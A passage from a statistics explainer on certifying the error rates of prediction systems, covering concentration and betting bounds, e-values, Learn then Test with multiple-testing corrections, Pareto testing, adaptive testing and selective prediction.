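where σ̂²ᵢ₋₁ estimates the variance from the earlier losses. Before any data arrive, the rule assumes a variance of 1/4, the largest possible. In the running example the first stake is 0.14, and later stakes settle near 0.25 if about 8% of photographs are misses.

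With the stake fixed at 0.22, testing the claim that the error rate is 10% multiplies the wealth by 1.022 for every correct set and by 0.802 for every miss. With 80 misses among 1,000 photographs, the wealth ends at 10.7, above the required 10. With 81 it ends at 8.4. For a 0-or-1 loss, the highest final wealth that any constant stake can produce is exp(n·h(R̂, R)), the reciprocal of the sharper Hoeffding formula, so both methods allow at most 80 misses if only the final wealth counts. Using the highest wealth reached along the way can allow slightly more misses. For example, if the last of the 1,000 photographs is one of 81 misses, the wealth was 10.5 just before it, which is enough.

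#### E-values

The bettor's wealth at any one time is an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis because, by Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ if the hypothesis is true.

Hoeffding's inequality also produces an e-value. Its factors have the form exp(s(R − Lᵢ) − s²/8), and their expected value under the claimed risk is at most 1 and generally less. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that for every Hoeffding factor, some betting factor of the form 1 − ν(Lᵢ − R) is at least as large whatever the loss. For samples of at least 40 ln(2/δ), which is 120 at δ = 10%, a betting interval can therefore always be made to fit inside Hoeffding's.

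They also prove that every martingale test of the mean of bounded data is a betting game of this form, with some choice of stakes. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are also special cases of the betting framework. In practice, then, how tight the bound is depends on how well the bettor chooses the stakes.

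The gain is largest for losses like those of the tumour outlines, which have a standard deviation of 10 points. A constant stake of about 0.68 would certify the 10% limit at a measured average of about 9.3%, compared with 8.5% for empirical Bernstein. The stake can be this high because losses far above 10% are rare.

#### The order of the examples

Unlike the other bounds, the betting bound depends on the order of the examples, so two developers with the same 1,000 losses can get slightly different bounds. The guarantee requires an order that doesn't depend on the losses, so a developer can't shuffle repeatedly and keep the best result.

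In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) use a random order chosen independently of the data, and point out that sorting the examples by the detector's score would break the martingale property. Kotte fixes 22 orders in advance and requires the bettor to succeed in all of them. This is safe but conservative, yet betting still certified 80 of the 716 configurations, more than either Hoeffding or Bernstein. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas tried averaging the final wealth over many random orders. The average is still an e-value, but they found that averaging neither helped nor hurt.

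The bound is fast to compute because the wealth rises steadily with R, so the developer can find the bound by repeatedly halving the search range. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas report that, for 300 values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, their interval took less than half a second to compute, while a competing interval by Phan and colleagues took more than 11 minutes.

### How many error-free examples does a certificate need?

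A simple way to compare the bounds is to give them a predictor that makes no mistakes on the calibration set. If the true error rate is α, the chance of seeing no misses in n examples is (1−α)ⁿ. The exact binomial bound falls to α or below when this chance is at most δ, which requires

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−α).

Wilks's 59 observations for a 95% tolerance limit come from the same calculation with α and δ both at 5%. For simple Hoeffding, the margin √(ln(1/δ)/2n) has to be no larger than α, so

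n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2α²).

At α = 5% and δ = 10%, the exact bound needs 45 error-free examples and the simple Hoeffding bound needs 461. The gap widens for stricter limits, and at α = 1% the numbers are 230 and 11,513. Zhou and Wang, who give both formulas, observe that the exact requirement is about 2α times the Hoeffding requirement.

These are the minimum sample sizes when the predictor makes no errors. With one error, the exact bound at α = 5% requires 77 examples instead of 45. Splitting δ among candidate thresholds also raises the requirement. Zhou and Wang divide a 10% failure probability among 200 candidates, and at a risk limit of 10% they need 73 error-free examples with the exact bound and 380 with Hoeffding. They have only 200 calibration examples, so Hoeffding could not certify even a perfect detector.

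With no misses, the sharper Hoeffding formula matches the exact one because exp(−n·h(0, α)) equals (1−α)ⁿ. Empirical Bernstein needs 141 examples because, even though the measured variance is zero, it still includes an allowance for underestimating the true variance. The betting bound with the stakes above needs 48, slightly more than the exact bound, because the stakes start small and never exceed 1.

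The middle column below shows how many misses each bound allows among the 1,000 photographs at α = δ = 10%. The last column shows how many error-free examples each bound requires at α = 5% and δ = 10%.

| Bound | Losses it covers | Misses accepted | Error-free examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 0 to 1 | 66 | 461 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0 to 1 | 72 | 141 |
| Sharper Hoeffding | 0 to 1 | 80 | 45 |
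| Betting (WSR) | 0 to 1 | about 80, depending on order | 48 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0 to 1 | 82 | 45 |
| Exact binomial | 0 or 1 only | 87 | 45 |

### How the bounds compare in simulations

Bates and colleagues tested the bounds on artificial losses with known means of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Some losses were either 0 or 1 (the Bernoulli distribution). The others followed Beta distributions, which can take any value between 0 and 1, with three different amounts of variation. For each setting, they drew between 100 and 10,000 losses, repeated this a million times, and recorded how often the bound was at least the true mean and how far above it the bound typically was.

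The betting bound was the tightest for every Beta distribution tested. For 0-or-1 losses, it performed about as well as Hoeffding–Bentkus, though in a closer comparison in the paper's appendix, Hoeffding–Bentkus was tighter more often, especially when the mean or δ was small. Simple Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein were never the tightest for 0-or-1 losses.

That comparison leaves out the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. Basu states that betting is provably tighter than Clopper–Pearson, but in a small test by Zhou and Wang, Clopper–Pearson was tighter on average. They drew 200 samples of 200 examples each, with a true error rate of 10% and δ set to 5%. The average upper bound was 18.7% for simple Hoeffding, 15.6% for betting and 14.3% for exact binomial. Two hundred samples are enough to detect gaps of this size, and the result agrees with the count of misses in the running example.

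#### Where the normal approximation fails

Bates and colleagues also included the bound that most introductory statistics courses teach. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent losses approximately follows a bell curve, and equals

R̂ + z σ̂/√n,

where z is the 1−δ quantile of the standard bell curve, about 1.28 for δ = 10%. The guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

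In the running example, the approximation is close to the exact bound. It allows 88 misses instead of 87, and its failure probability is about 11.2% when the true error rate is 10%.

This bound can be badly wrong for rare errors. Suppose the true error rate is 0.1% and the developer has 1,000 examples. The chance of seeing no misses is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Then R̂ and σ̂ are both zero, so the upper bound is zero, and the developer concludes that the predictor never errs. The bound therefore fails 37% of the time instead of the intended 10%.

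In the simulations, too, the bound from the normal approximation held less often than promised when the mean was small, unless the sample was large. It failed in so many settings that Bates and colleagues left it out of their comparison of tightness. The problem is worst for high-stakes systems, where guarantees matter most, because their developers usually want low risk limits.

### When the loss has no maximum

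All the bounds so far assume that the loss has a known maximum, but some natural losses don't have one. For example, if a system predicts a location and the loss is the distance from the true location to the nearest point in the prediction set, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

No useful upper bound exists if the loss is assumed only to be non-negative with a finite mean. Bates and colleagues derive from a 1956 theorem of Bahadur and Savage that any bound valid for all such losses must be infinite with probability at least 1−δ.

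A calibration set can easily miss a rare disaster. Suppose that one case in a million has a loss of one billion and every other loss is at most 1. A calibration set of 1,000 examples contains no such case with probability 99.9%, and the measured average is then at most 1, although the true risk is at least 1,000. The data would be the same if the disaster were ten times larger, so no finite number computed from the data can bound the risk for every size of disaster. A maximum loss M solves this problem because an event with probability p can then add at most pM to the risk.

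The Pinelis–Utev inequality replaces the maximum with a limit on the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the loss divided by its mean. If this ratio is at most c, then for t between 0 and R

P(R̂ ≤ t) ≤ exp(−(n/(c²+1)) · [1 + (t/R) ln(t/(eR))]).

The developer can invert this in the usual way. Because t and R appear in the formula only as the ratio t/R, the upper bound is a multiple of the measured average. With 1,000 examples and δ = 10%, the multiple is about 1.10 for c = 1 and about 2.5 for c = 10. Once c exceeds about 21, the bound is infinite. In the billion-loss example the ratio is about 1,000, so the assumption rules out the kind of case that makes a bound impossible.

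Because c is hard to know, Bates and colleagues suggest either treating it as an assumption to vary or estimating it from the sample. They estimated it in their simulations, which used three kinds of unbounded loss, each in a version where very large values are rare and one where they are more common. The Pinelis–Utev bound with the estimated ratio held as often as it should in every setting. The normal approximation was always much tighter, but it failed far more often than allowed when very large losses were more common.

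Despite this success, the estimated version is not a guarantee, because a sample that misses the billion-loss case also gives a small estimate of c. The guarantee applies only if the developer has a reason outside the data to believe that c is limited. Capping the loss is often easier to defend. If the developer counts every distance above 10 kilometres as 10, any bound for bounded losses applies, but it controls only the capped risk and does not show how bad the worst cases are.

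### Matching the bound to the loss

For a 0-or-1 loss, the developer should use the exact binomial bound. Bates and colleagues recommend it in every such case, and the later comparisons do not contradict this. It allows more misses than any other valid bound in the running example, does not depend on the order of the data, and takes one line of code.

For a loss that can take values between 0 and 1, they recommend the betting bound. It is much tighter than Hoeffding–Bentkus when the losses vary little, but only slightly tighter, if at all, when nearly all of them are 0 or 1. Hoeffding–Bentkus is a reasonable choice for nearly binary losses, or when the developer wants a bound that does not depend on the order of the data. Empirical Bernstein has a closed formula that is easy to audit, but its constants make it a second choice for small samples. Simple Hoeffding is useful mainly for explanations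 and quick estimates by hand.

MAPIE offers the Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting bounds for risk-controlling prediction sets. For a custom implementation, the formulas from Bates and colleagues are a better source than MAPIE's documentation, which omits a square from the variance estimate for the betting bound and a square root from the one for the Bernstein bound.

If the loss is unbounded, one can justify a cap on it, justify a limit on its coefficient of variation, or use the normal approximation, which has no finite-sample guarantee. Bates and colleagues accept the approximation when the sample is moderately large and extreme losses are very unlikely.

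The developer has to choose the bound, along with α and δ, before seeing the calibration data. A developer who computes both the betting and exact bounds on the same photographs and uses the lower one has two chances to be wrong. Splitting δ between the bounds would restore the guarantee, but with 5% for each, the developer could accept only 84 misses under the exact bound instead of 87. The split can therefore raise the bounds by more than the developer gains from picking the lower one.

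## What if error does not fall steadily with the threshold, or several settings are tuned together?

The RCPS proof requires all the unsafe thresholds to lie on one side of the safe ones. Many useful measures of error don't meet this requirement, and a system with two or more adjustable settings has no single line of thresholds to search along. Angelopoulos and colleagues designed Learn then Test (LTT) for these cases.

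### A risk that rises and falls

Suppose a system labels the objects in photographs and returns every label whose score is at least 1−λ. The developer wants to limit the *false discovery rate*, the average share of returned labels that are wrong. A quarter of the photographs show a dog and its owner in a park, with no frisbee. The system scores "dog" at 0.95, "frisbee" at 0.80 and "person" at 0.60. The other photographs show kitchens with an oven and a sink but no toaster. The system scores "oven" at 0.97, "sink" at 0.92 and "toaster" at 0.35.

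| λ | Labels in the park | Labels in the kitchen | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | dog | oven, sink | 0% |
| 0.3 | dog, frisbee | oven, sink | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | dog, frisbee, person | oven, sink | 8.3% |
| 0.7 | dog, frisbee, person | oven, sink, toaster | 33.3% |

The error rate falls between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 because adding a correct label lowers the share of labels that are wrong. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 meet a 10% limit, but 0.3 does not.

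For this loss, the safe end of the range is the low end, so the developer would run the RCPS search upwards from λ = 0.1. In the mirrored proof, λ* is the largest safe threshold, which here is just below 0.65. The proof assumes that every unsafe threshold lies above λ*, so the developer could choose one only by passing λ* because of a wrong bound there. That assumption fails here because 0.3 is unsafe but lies below λ*. The developer can therefore choose 0.3 without reaching λ*, and a correct bound at λ* does not prevent this.

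The search is still valid if the developer stops at the first failure, because the first unsafe threshold along the search path can serve as λ* in the proof. But with correct bounds, the search stops before λ = 0.2, where "frisbee" enters, and never reaches the safe thresholds around 0.5 that also return "person".

### One test for each setting

LTT treats choosing a setting as *multiple hypothesis testing*. *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) compares this to an online shop that tests many website changes at once and wants to avoid even one false success.

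The developer first trains the model (the "learn" part) and then does the following:

1. List a finite number of candidate settings, λ₁ to λ_N, before looking at the calibration set. A setting can be a single threshold or a combination of several.
2. For each candidate, state the *null hypothesis* that its risk exceeds α, and compute a p-value for it from the calibration losses, using one of the tail formulas from the previous section.
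3. Apply a correction that keeps the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of wrongly certifying even one candidate, at or below δ. Certify the candidates whose null hypotheses the corrected test rejects.

Writing Λ̂ for the set of certified candidates, the theorem is

P(R(λ) ≤ α for every λ in Λ̂) ≥ 1−δ.

A candidate is unsafe exactly when its null hypothesis is true, so certifying any unsafe candidate is a family-wise error, which happens with probability at most δ. All certified candidates are therefore safe together with probability at least 1 − δ.

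The guarantee covers the whole certified set, so the developer can deploy any setting in it and use the same calibration data to choose one. For the labelling system, the natural choice is the certified threshold that returns the most labels. The guarantee covers only the risk, so if the developer picks the setting with the best measured speed or usefulness, that measurement is still subject to the selection effect.

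The certified set can also be empty, in which case the developer deploys nothing.

### Why a p-value and an upper bound give the same answer

For one fixed setting, let U_ε be the upper confidence bound with failure probability ε. Tolerating more failures gives a lower bound, so U_ε falls as ε rises. Farzaneh and Simeone define the p-value as the smallest ε at which U_ε is at or below α. It follows that

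p ≤ δ exactly when U_δ ≤ α.

In the running example, this is why the exact binomial p-value and the exact binomial bound both accept 87 misses and reject 88.

The same equivalence shows that the p-value is valid. If the true risk is above α and the upper bound U_δ is at or below α, then the bound is below the true risk, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument does not require the risk to be an average. Farzaneh and Simeone also apply it to the 90th percentile of packet delays in a wireless network, using a different upper bound.

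### Sharing out the failure probability

The correction in LTT's last step determines how much evidence each candidate needs. To compare the possible corrections, suppose the developer has five candidate thresholds for the labelling system and 1,000 calibration photographs, with α and δ at 10%. The loss is 1 when more than a fifth of the returned labels are wrong and 0 otherwise, so the exact binomial p-value still applies. This loss can also fall when the system adds a label.

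| λ | Losses of 1 | p-value | Bonferroni | Fixed sequence | Graphical (level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 0.06% | certified | certified | certified (2%) |
| 0.3 | 85 | 6.1% | no | certified | no (4%) |
| 0.5 | 92 | 22% | no | no, stop | no (2%) |
| 0.7 | 78 | 1.0% | certified | not tested | certified (2%) |
| 0.9 | 82 | 3.0% | no | not tested | certified (4%) |

#### Bonferroni

The *Bonferroni correction* is the equal division of δ from the second section, so each of the five candidates has to pass at 2%. Each unsafe candidate passes with probability at most 2%, and there are at most five of them, so the chance that any passes is at most 10%. Adding the probabilities does not require the tests to be independent, which matters because all five p-values come from the same photographs.

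At a level of 2%, a candidate must have at most 80 losses to pass, instead of 87. In the example, 0.1 and 0.7 pass, and the developer deploys 0.7. The true family-wise error rate under Bonferroni is typically far below δ. Neighbouring thresholds give nearly the same labels, so the calibration sets on which they pass by luck are largely the same, but the correction counts these sets separately for each threshold.

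#### Fixed-sequence testing

In *fixed-sequence testing*, the developer orders the candidates before seeing the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The developer does not need to divide δ among the candidates, because a family-wise error can happen only if the first unsafe candidate in the order passes its test. Every candidate before it is safe, and the developer reaches later ones only if it passes. It passes with probability at most δ, so the probability of a family-wise error is also at most δ.

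Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the family-wise error rate is the probability that this candidate passes. If its risk is barely above α and its p-value is close to uniform, that probability is close to the limit δ, so the procedure is only slightly conservative.

The weakness is that testing stops at the first failure. In the example, the developer starts at 0.1, certifies it and 0.3, fails to certify 0.5, and never tests 0.7 or 0.9. If λ = 0.1 had produced 88 losses, the developer would have certified nothing, even though the p-value at 0.7 is 1.0%. Starting from 0.9 would have worked better on these data, but the developer cannot choose the order after seeing them. Any order fixed in advance is valid, though a poor one certifies fewer settings.

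A *multi-start* version reduces this risk. The developer picks several starting points in advance and divides δ among them. With starts at 0.1 and 0.7, each given 5%, the developer would certify 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9.

Fixed-sequence testing also links LTT to RCPS, as Hulsman observed. When the loss is monotone, the developer can test from the largest λ downwards. Because p ≤ δ exactly when the upper bound is at or below α, testing stops where the RCPS search would, and the smallest certified threshold is the RCPS threshold on that grid. RCPS requires the bound to be strictly below α, but this matters only in a tie. The same sequence of tests remains valid when the risk is not monotone.

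#### Graphical testing

*Sequential graphical testing*, which Bretz and colleagues introduced in 2009, lets a certified candidate pass its share of δ on to others. The developer gives each candidate i a starting budget δᵢ, with the budgets adding up to δ, and draws arrows between candidates. The weight gᵢⱼ on an arrow is the share of i's budget that goes to j if i passes, and the weights leaving each candidate add up to at most 1. Whenever some candidate i has a p-value at or below its current budget, the developer certifies it and updates the rest:

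δⱼ ← δⱼ + δᵢgᵢⱼ, and gₖⱼ ← (gₖⱼ + gₖᵢgᵢⱼ) / (1 − gₖᵢgᵢₖ).

The second update reroutes arrows that pointed to i, so that they now lead where i's own arrows led.

The last column of the table uses a simple chain, known as the *fallback procedure*. Each threshold starts with a budget of 2%, and if it passes its test, its whole budget is added to that of the next threshold. The threshold 0.1 passes, which raises the budget of 0.3 to 4%, but 0.3 fails because its p-value is 6.1%. The threshold 0.5 fails with its own 2%. The threshold 0.7 passes with its own 2%, which raises the budget of 0.9 to 4%, and 0.9 passes because its p-value is 3.0%. The developer can deploy 0.9, which neither of the other corrections certified. Putting the whole 10% on 0.1 and keeping the same chain gives fixed-sequence testing.

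The chance that any unsafe candidate passes is at most δ, for nearly the same reason as with Bonferroni. Suppose that every safe candidate has passed and its budget has gone to the remaining candidates. The unsafe candidates' budgets then add up to at most δ. Until an unsafe candidate passes, none of them can have a larger budget than it has in this case, so their chances of passing also add up to at most δ.

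Statisticians developed graphical testing for clinical trials with perhaps two major and two minor outcomes. Angelopoulos and colleagues were surprised that it also works well for grids of thousands of settings. However, the developer has to design the graph using knowledge of the problem, and Angelopoulos and colleagues describe their own graphs as somewhat hand-designed.

### Why not one bound for all thresholds?

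A developer could avoid multiple testing with a *uniform* bound, which lies above the true risk at every threshold at once with probability 1−δ. Any threshold whose bound is at or below α would then be safe to deploy. Such a bound is only slightly wider than a pointwise one for monotone losses, but it tends to be much wider for other losses.

This is partly because the measured risk can change at so many places. With 4,000 photographs and 80 possible labels there are up to 320,000 scores, and the measured false discovery rate can jump whenever λ passes one of them. A uniform bound has to allow for errors at all of these points, including those where the true risk is far below α and a slightly low bound would do no harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived a new uniform bound with carefully tuned constants, but still found it very conservative for false discovery control until the calibration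 set has around 100,000 examples.

One experiment compared the methods on simulated losses with a V-shaped risk curve, using 5,000 examples, 1,000 candidate thresholds and δ = 10%. With a risk limit of 20%, Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing certified thresholds up to 0.56, while the uniform bound certified none. The naive rule, which accepts any threshold with measured risk below 20%, reached 0.73 but gave no guarantee.

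Their experiment on real photographs used 4,000 MS-COCO images for calibration and 1,000 for testing, with 1,001 candidate thresholds, a false discovery limit of 20% and δ = 10%. The uniform bound again did poorly over 100 random splits. They report that fixed-sequence testing has much more power than Bonferroni across their experiments, but the practical difference can be small. When they raised the limit to 50%, the median number of returned labels was 6 with fixed-sequence testing and 5 with Bonferroni or the uniform bound. The 90th percentile was 13 with fixed-sequence testing or Bonferroni and 12 with the uniform bound.

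Under Bonferroni, the Hoeffding margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 4,000 examples and δ = 10%, it is 1.7 percentage points for one candidate and 3.4 points for 1,001. A developer who doesn't know a good order for testing the candidates therefore loses little by using Bonferroni when the calibration set is large and the error limit is loose.

### Several risks at once

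A developer may want to limit more than one kind of error, each with its own α. The null hypothesis for a setting is then that at least one risk exceeds its limit, and the p-value for this hypothesis is the largest of the p-values for the individual risks. If a risk exceeds its limit, its p-value is at or below δ with probability at most δ. The largest p-value is at least as big, so the same bound applies to it. The developer therefore doesn't need to divide δ among the risks, however their p-values depend on each other.

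The guarantee covers only the risks that are tested. Farzaneh and Simeone tuned a scheduler that shares radio capacity between two classes of wireless users, with limits of 10 and 12 milliseconds on their average delays. When they tested only the first delay, the second exceeded its limit in 83% of 100 runs, and when they tested only the second, the first exceeded its limit in 87%. When they tested both, the results were concentrated within the two limits.

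#### Outliers and coverage together

Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Their system declares an image an outlier if a detector's score is too high, and otherwise returns a prediction set. They allowed at most 5% of ordinary images to be wrongly declared outliers, and at most 1% of the remaining ordinary images to have a set that omits the true class. One threshold controls the detector and another controls the size of the sets. They took a grid of about a thousand values for each threshold and tested the resulting pairs, around a million, with graphs on 8,000 calibration images.

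At δ = 10%, the graphical procedure broke at least one limit in 10% of 1,000 random splits, so the paper concludes that it hits the target exactly. The match may not be exact, because each split had only 2,000 test images for measuring the risks. For a risk of 1%, that gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Some of the apparent violations must be noise in the test set, and some real ones must have gone unnoticed. Still, the result shows that the procedure was not very conservative.

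The system also flagged more than 99% of 10,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs as outliers. The guarantee concerns only ordinary images, so it does not cover this result, which was measured on one kind of outlier.

The choice of candidates also mattered. All the detector's scores lay between 0.890 and 0.899, so only nine of 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds would have fallen in the useful range. Angelopoulos and colleagues rescaled the scores by hand and noted that they could have used the training data to do this. A developer should use the training data, because the candidates must not depend on the calibration set.

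#### Three risks in object detection

Their largest example is *instance segmentation*, in which a system finds each object in a photograph, outlines it and names it. They took a ready-made detector and tuned three thresholds: one for which objects to keep, one for how generously to draw the outlines and one for how many class names to return for each object. They required the following on average, with δ = 10%:

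- The system finds and correctly names at least 50% of the objects.
- The overlap between predicted and true outlines, as a share of their combined area, is at least 50%.
- For at least 75% of the predicted objects, the returned names include the right one.

These targets are harder to meet than they look, because any object the detector reports that matches nothing in the photograph is scored as having zero overlap and wrong names.

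The grid had 50 × 5 × 25 = 6,250 combinations, and each split used 3,000 photographs for calibration and 2,000 for testing. Since every threshold can affect all three risks, there was no obvious order for fixed-sequence testing. Besides Bonferroni, they used *split fixed-sequence testing*, which uses one part of the calibration data to find a path of settings along which the p-values for the three risks are nearly equal, and the other part to test the settings along that path. The order therefore doesn't depend on the data used for the tests.

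Over 1,000 splits, the share of returned objects with the right name was close to its limit, while the other two measures were well above theirs. This gap comes mostly from how Angelopoulos and colleagues chose among the certified settings, though such a gap can also be a sign of loose bounds. They first minimized the size of the sets of names, which pushed the naming risk towards its limit. They then chose among the remaining options to find more objects and improve the outlines. A different order of preference would have left different measures well above their limits.

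### Pareto testing

With many settings and several goals, most combinations are not worth testing because another combination is better in every respect. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) use this to shorten the list. They divide the calibration data into two parts. They use the first part to estimate all the risks and any quantity that the developer wants to minimise without a guarantee, such as computing time. They keep only the *Pareto frontier*, the settings that no other setting beats on all counts, and order them from the smallest estimated p-value to the largest. They then run fixed-sequence testing in this order on the second part and pick the certified setting where the quantity to be minimised is lowest.

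Splitting the data reduces precision, but Bonferroni over a large grid reduces it more. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 6,480 settings and α = δ = 10%. With simple Hoeffding margins, Bonferroni on all the examples accepts a measured error of up to about 2.6%, while fixed-sequence testing on half of them accepts up to about 5.2%. This comparison assumes the settings are ordered well enough to avoid an early failure.

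Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a language model with 12 layers, in five text classification tasks. Three thresholds made the model faster by dropping unimportant words, stopping after fewer layers, or removing some of the attention heads, which relate words to one another. The researchers searched 6,480 combinations of thresholds for the one that needed the least computation while limiting the loss of accuracy relative to the full model, with δ = 10%. Among the methods with a guarantee, Pareto testing found the settings that needed the least computation in every task and at every risk limit. Split fixed-sequence testing ordered the settings by p-value alone, so it could not distinguish between settings with similar accuracy that needed very different amounts of computation. Graphical testing on a three-dimensional grid did well at strict limits but often did worse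 at looser ones. Two rules without a correction for multiple testing broke the limit more often than δ allows.

The developer does not have to evaluate the whole grid. An off-the-shelf optimiser gave reasonable results after trying only 50 settings, although trying more improved them.

In one experiment, they also limited the loss of accuracy in the worst class to 15%. For each class, they defined a loss that equals the usual one for examples of that class and α for all other examples. The average of this loss is at most α exactly when the average within the class is. Limiting every class therefore means controlling several ordinary risks, and the largest of their p-values tests all the limits together. The same method could set a separate limit for the night photographs from the first section, but a rare group contributes little to such an average, so it needs a large calibration set.

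Farzaneh and Simeone describe an extension that replaces the single sequence with a branching graph of settings, built partly from prior knowledge about which are likely to be reliable. They used it to choose among 100 prompts for a language model that classifies film reviews, and it found shorter acceptable prompts than LTT or Pareto testing did.

This extension has a weaker guarantee, however, because it limits the expected share of unsafe settings among those it certifies, not the chance of certifying any unsafe setting. The developer deploys only one certified setting, in this case the shortest prompt. If one certified prompt in ten is unsafe, the shortest could be the unsafe one. A developer who needs the guarantee to hold for the deployed setting can get this by controlling the family-wise error rate instead.

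### Testing adaptively

LTT evaluates every candidate on the whole calibration set, which is wasteful if each evaluation requires a robot trial, a long simulation or a paid call to a language model. A few examples are often enough to show that a candidate is bad. But an ordinary p-value is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, and a developer who checks it after every example and stops at the first low value has many chances to get one by luck.

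*Adaptive LTT*, a method by Zecchin and colleagues, replaces these p-values with the betting game from the previous section. Each candidate has its own bettor, who bets against the claim that the candidate's risk exceeds α. Farzaneh and Simeone explain the method in detail.

The stake can be anything below 1/(1−α), at which a loss of 1 would reduce the wealth to zero. The guarantee covers the highest wealth ever reached, so the developer may check the wealth after every example. With K candidates and a Bonferroni correction, the developer certifies a candidate once its wealth reaches K/δ. The developer can also use all the results so far to choose which candidate to evaluate next, and can stop as soon as enough have passed.

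Farzaneh and Simeone tried this on the wireless scheduler with 20 candidates and δ = 10%, so a candidate's wealth had to reach 200 to pass. They capped delays at 20 milliseconds and divided by 20, so the 10-millisecond limit became α = 0.5, and they set the stake to 1.5. With a constant delay of 6 milliseconds, a candidate's wealth would grow by 30% per simulated episode and reach 200 after 21 episodes. With a constant delay of 9 milliseconds, it would grow by 7.5% per episode and take 74. Spreading 2,000 episodes evenly would give each candidate 100, many more than the good ones need.

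Farzaneh and Simeone's adaptive rule usually evaluated the uncertified candidate with the greatest wealth, and chose at random a quarter of the time. With the Bonferroni correction, it needed about 335 episodes to find half as many safe candidates as random selection found in 2,000. With control of the expected share of unsafe settings instead, it needed about 150. They write that in this second case random selection needed all 2,000 episodes to reach the same halfway level. That seems inconsistent, because the level is half of what random selection found by the end, so the true saving is probably smaller than the ratio of 2,000 to 150 suggests. The adaptive rule was still ahead throughout, including at the end.

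The wealth at any stopping time is an e-value, and e-values allow a better correction than Bonferroni. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) builds on the *closure principle*, under which the developer certifies a candidate only if, for every group that includes it, a test rejects the claim that every candidate in the group is unsafe. If the developer certifies any unsafe candidate, the test for the group of all unsafe candidates must have wrongly rejected a true claim, which has probability at most δ. The paper tests each group using the average of its candidates' e-values, which is itself an e-value.

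Suppose two candidates have e-values of 14 and 8, and δ is 10%. Bonferroni requires 20 and certifies neither. The developer can instead certify the first candidate because its e-value and the average of the two, 11, are both above 1/δ = 10. The second candidate fails because 8 is below 10. Hartog and Lei prove that this approach always certifies at least as many candidates as the corresponding method that converts each e-value into the p-value 1/e. The number of groups doubles with each additional candidate, but Hartog and Lei give fast algorithms for chains and for any graph without loops.

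P-values can be the better choice when the sample size is fixed and good p-values are available. Hartog and Lei warn that the best e-values can then be much weaker, and the better way of combining e-values generally does not make up for this. A developer who already has 1,000 labelled photographs and can evaluate every threshold on them with almost no extra effort should use ordinary LTT.

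## How is error controlled when a system may decline to answer?

Some systems can return only one answer, so they cannot reduce their error rate by returning a larger prediction set. A voice assistant, for example, can take only one action, but it can decline to answer when its confidence is low and pass the input to a person or a slower model.

Suppose the image classifier returns its top class if that class's score is at least λ and declines to answer otherwise. A higher λ means fewer answers. The *answer rate* is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and the *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers.

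### Two ways to count wrong answers

There are two natural losses for such a system, and papers often confuse them. The first is 1 when the system answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise, including when it declines. Its average over all inputs is the share of inputs that receive a wrong answer. The selective risk divides this share by the answer rate:

selective risk = P(answered and wrong) / P(answered).

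The table shows both for 1,000 calibration photographs. The classifier's top class is wrong for 200 of them. The p-values are for the hypothesis that the selective risk exceeds 10%.

| λ | Answered | Wrong answers | Wrong, as share of all inputs | Wrong, as share of answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 9 | 0.9% | 9.0% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 18 | 1.8% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 44 | 4.4% | 7.3% | 1.5% |
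| 0.5 | 800 | 100 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 99% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% | 20.0% | near 100% |

Raising λ can only remove answers, so it cannot increase the number of wrong ones. The first loss is therefore monotone, and the RCPS proof applies to it. The selective risk is not monotone, because raising λ also removes correct answers. In the table, the selective risk rises from 6% to 9% as λ goes from 0.8 to 0.9, because a few of the classifier's most confident answers are wrong.

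The two losses can lead to very different systems. With a 10% limit on the first loss, the exact binomial bound allows up to 87 wrong answers among the 1,000 photographs. If the classifier answered 750 photographs at that threshold, 11.6% of its answers would be wrong. The gap grows as the answer rate falls, since a system can meet a limit on the first loss by answering rarely. The first loss suits an operator who is harmed by every wrong action, but someone who has to decide whether to trust an answer needs a limit on the selective risk.

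### A correction that was not needed

In March 2026, Basu compared nine kinds of error bound for an assistant that reuses stored responses. A small classifier predicts what the user is asking for. If the classifier's score is high enough, the assistant serves the stored response, and otherwise it calls a large language model. Basu limited the monotone loss, which is the share of all requests that get a wrong stored response.

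On MASSIVE, a collection of requests to voice assistants, Basu used 549 calibration requests and 100 candidate thresholds, with α and δ both set to 10%. Dividing δ among the thresholds gave a Hoeffding margin of 7.9 percentage points, and the assistant answered 73.8% of the test requests from storage. Fixed-sequence testing at the full δ reduced the margin to 4.6 points and raised the share answered from storage to 94.0%.

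Bates and colleagues never divide δ for a monotone loss, because their proof needs the bound to hold at only one threshold. Basu calls the divided version the standard form of RCPS and credits LTT with the improvement, but RCPS with the same Hoeffding bound would also have answered 94.0%. The 20-point difference comes from dividing δ unnecessarily, so it gives no reason to prefer LTT to RCPS for this loss.

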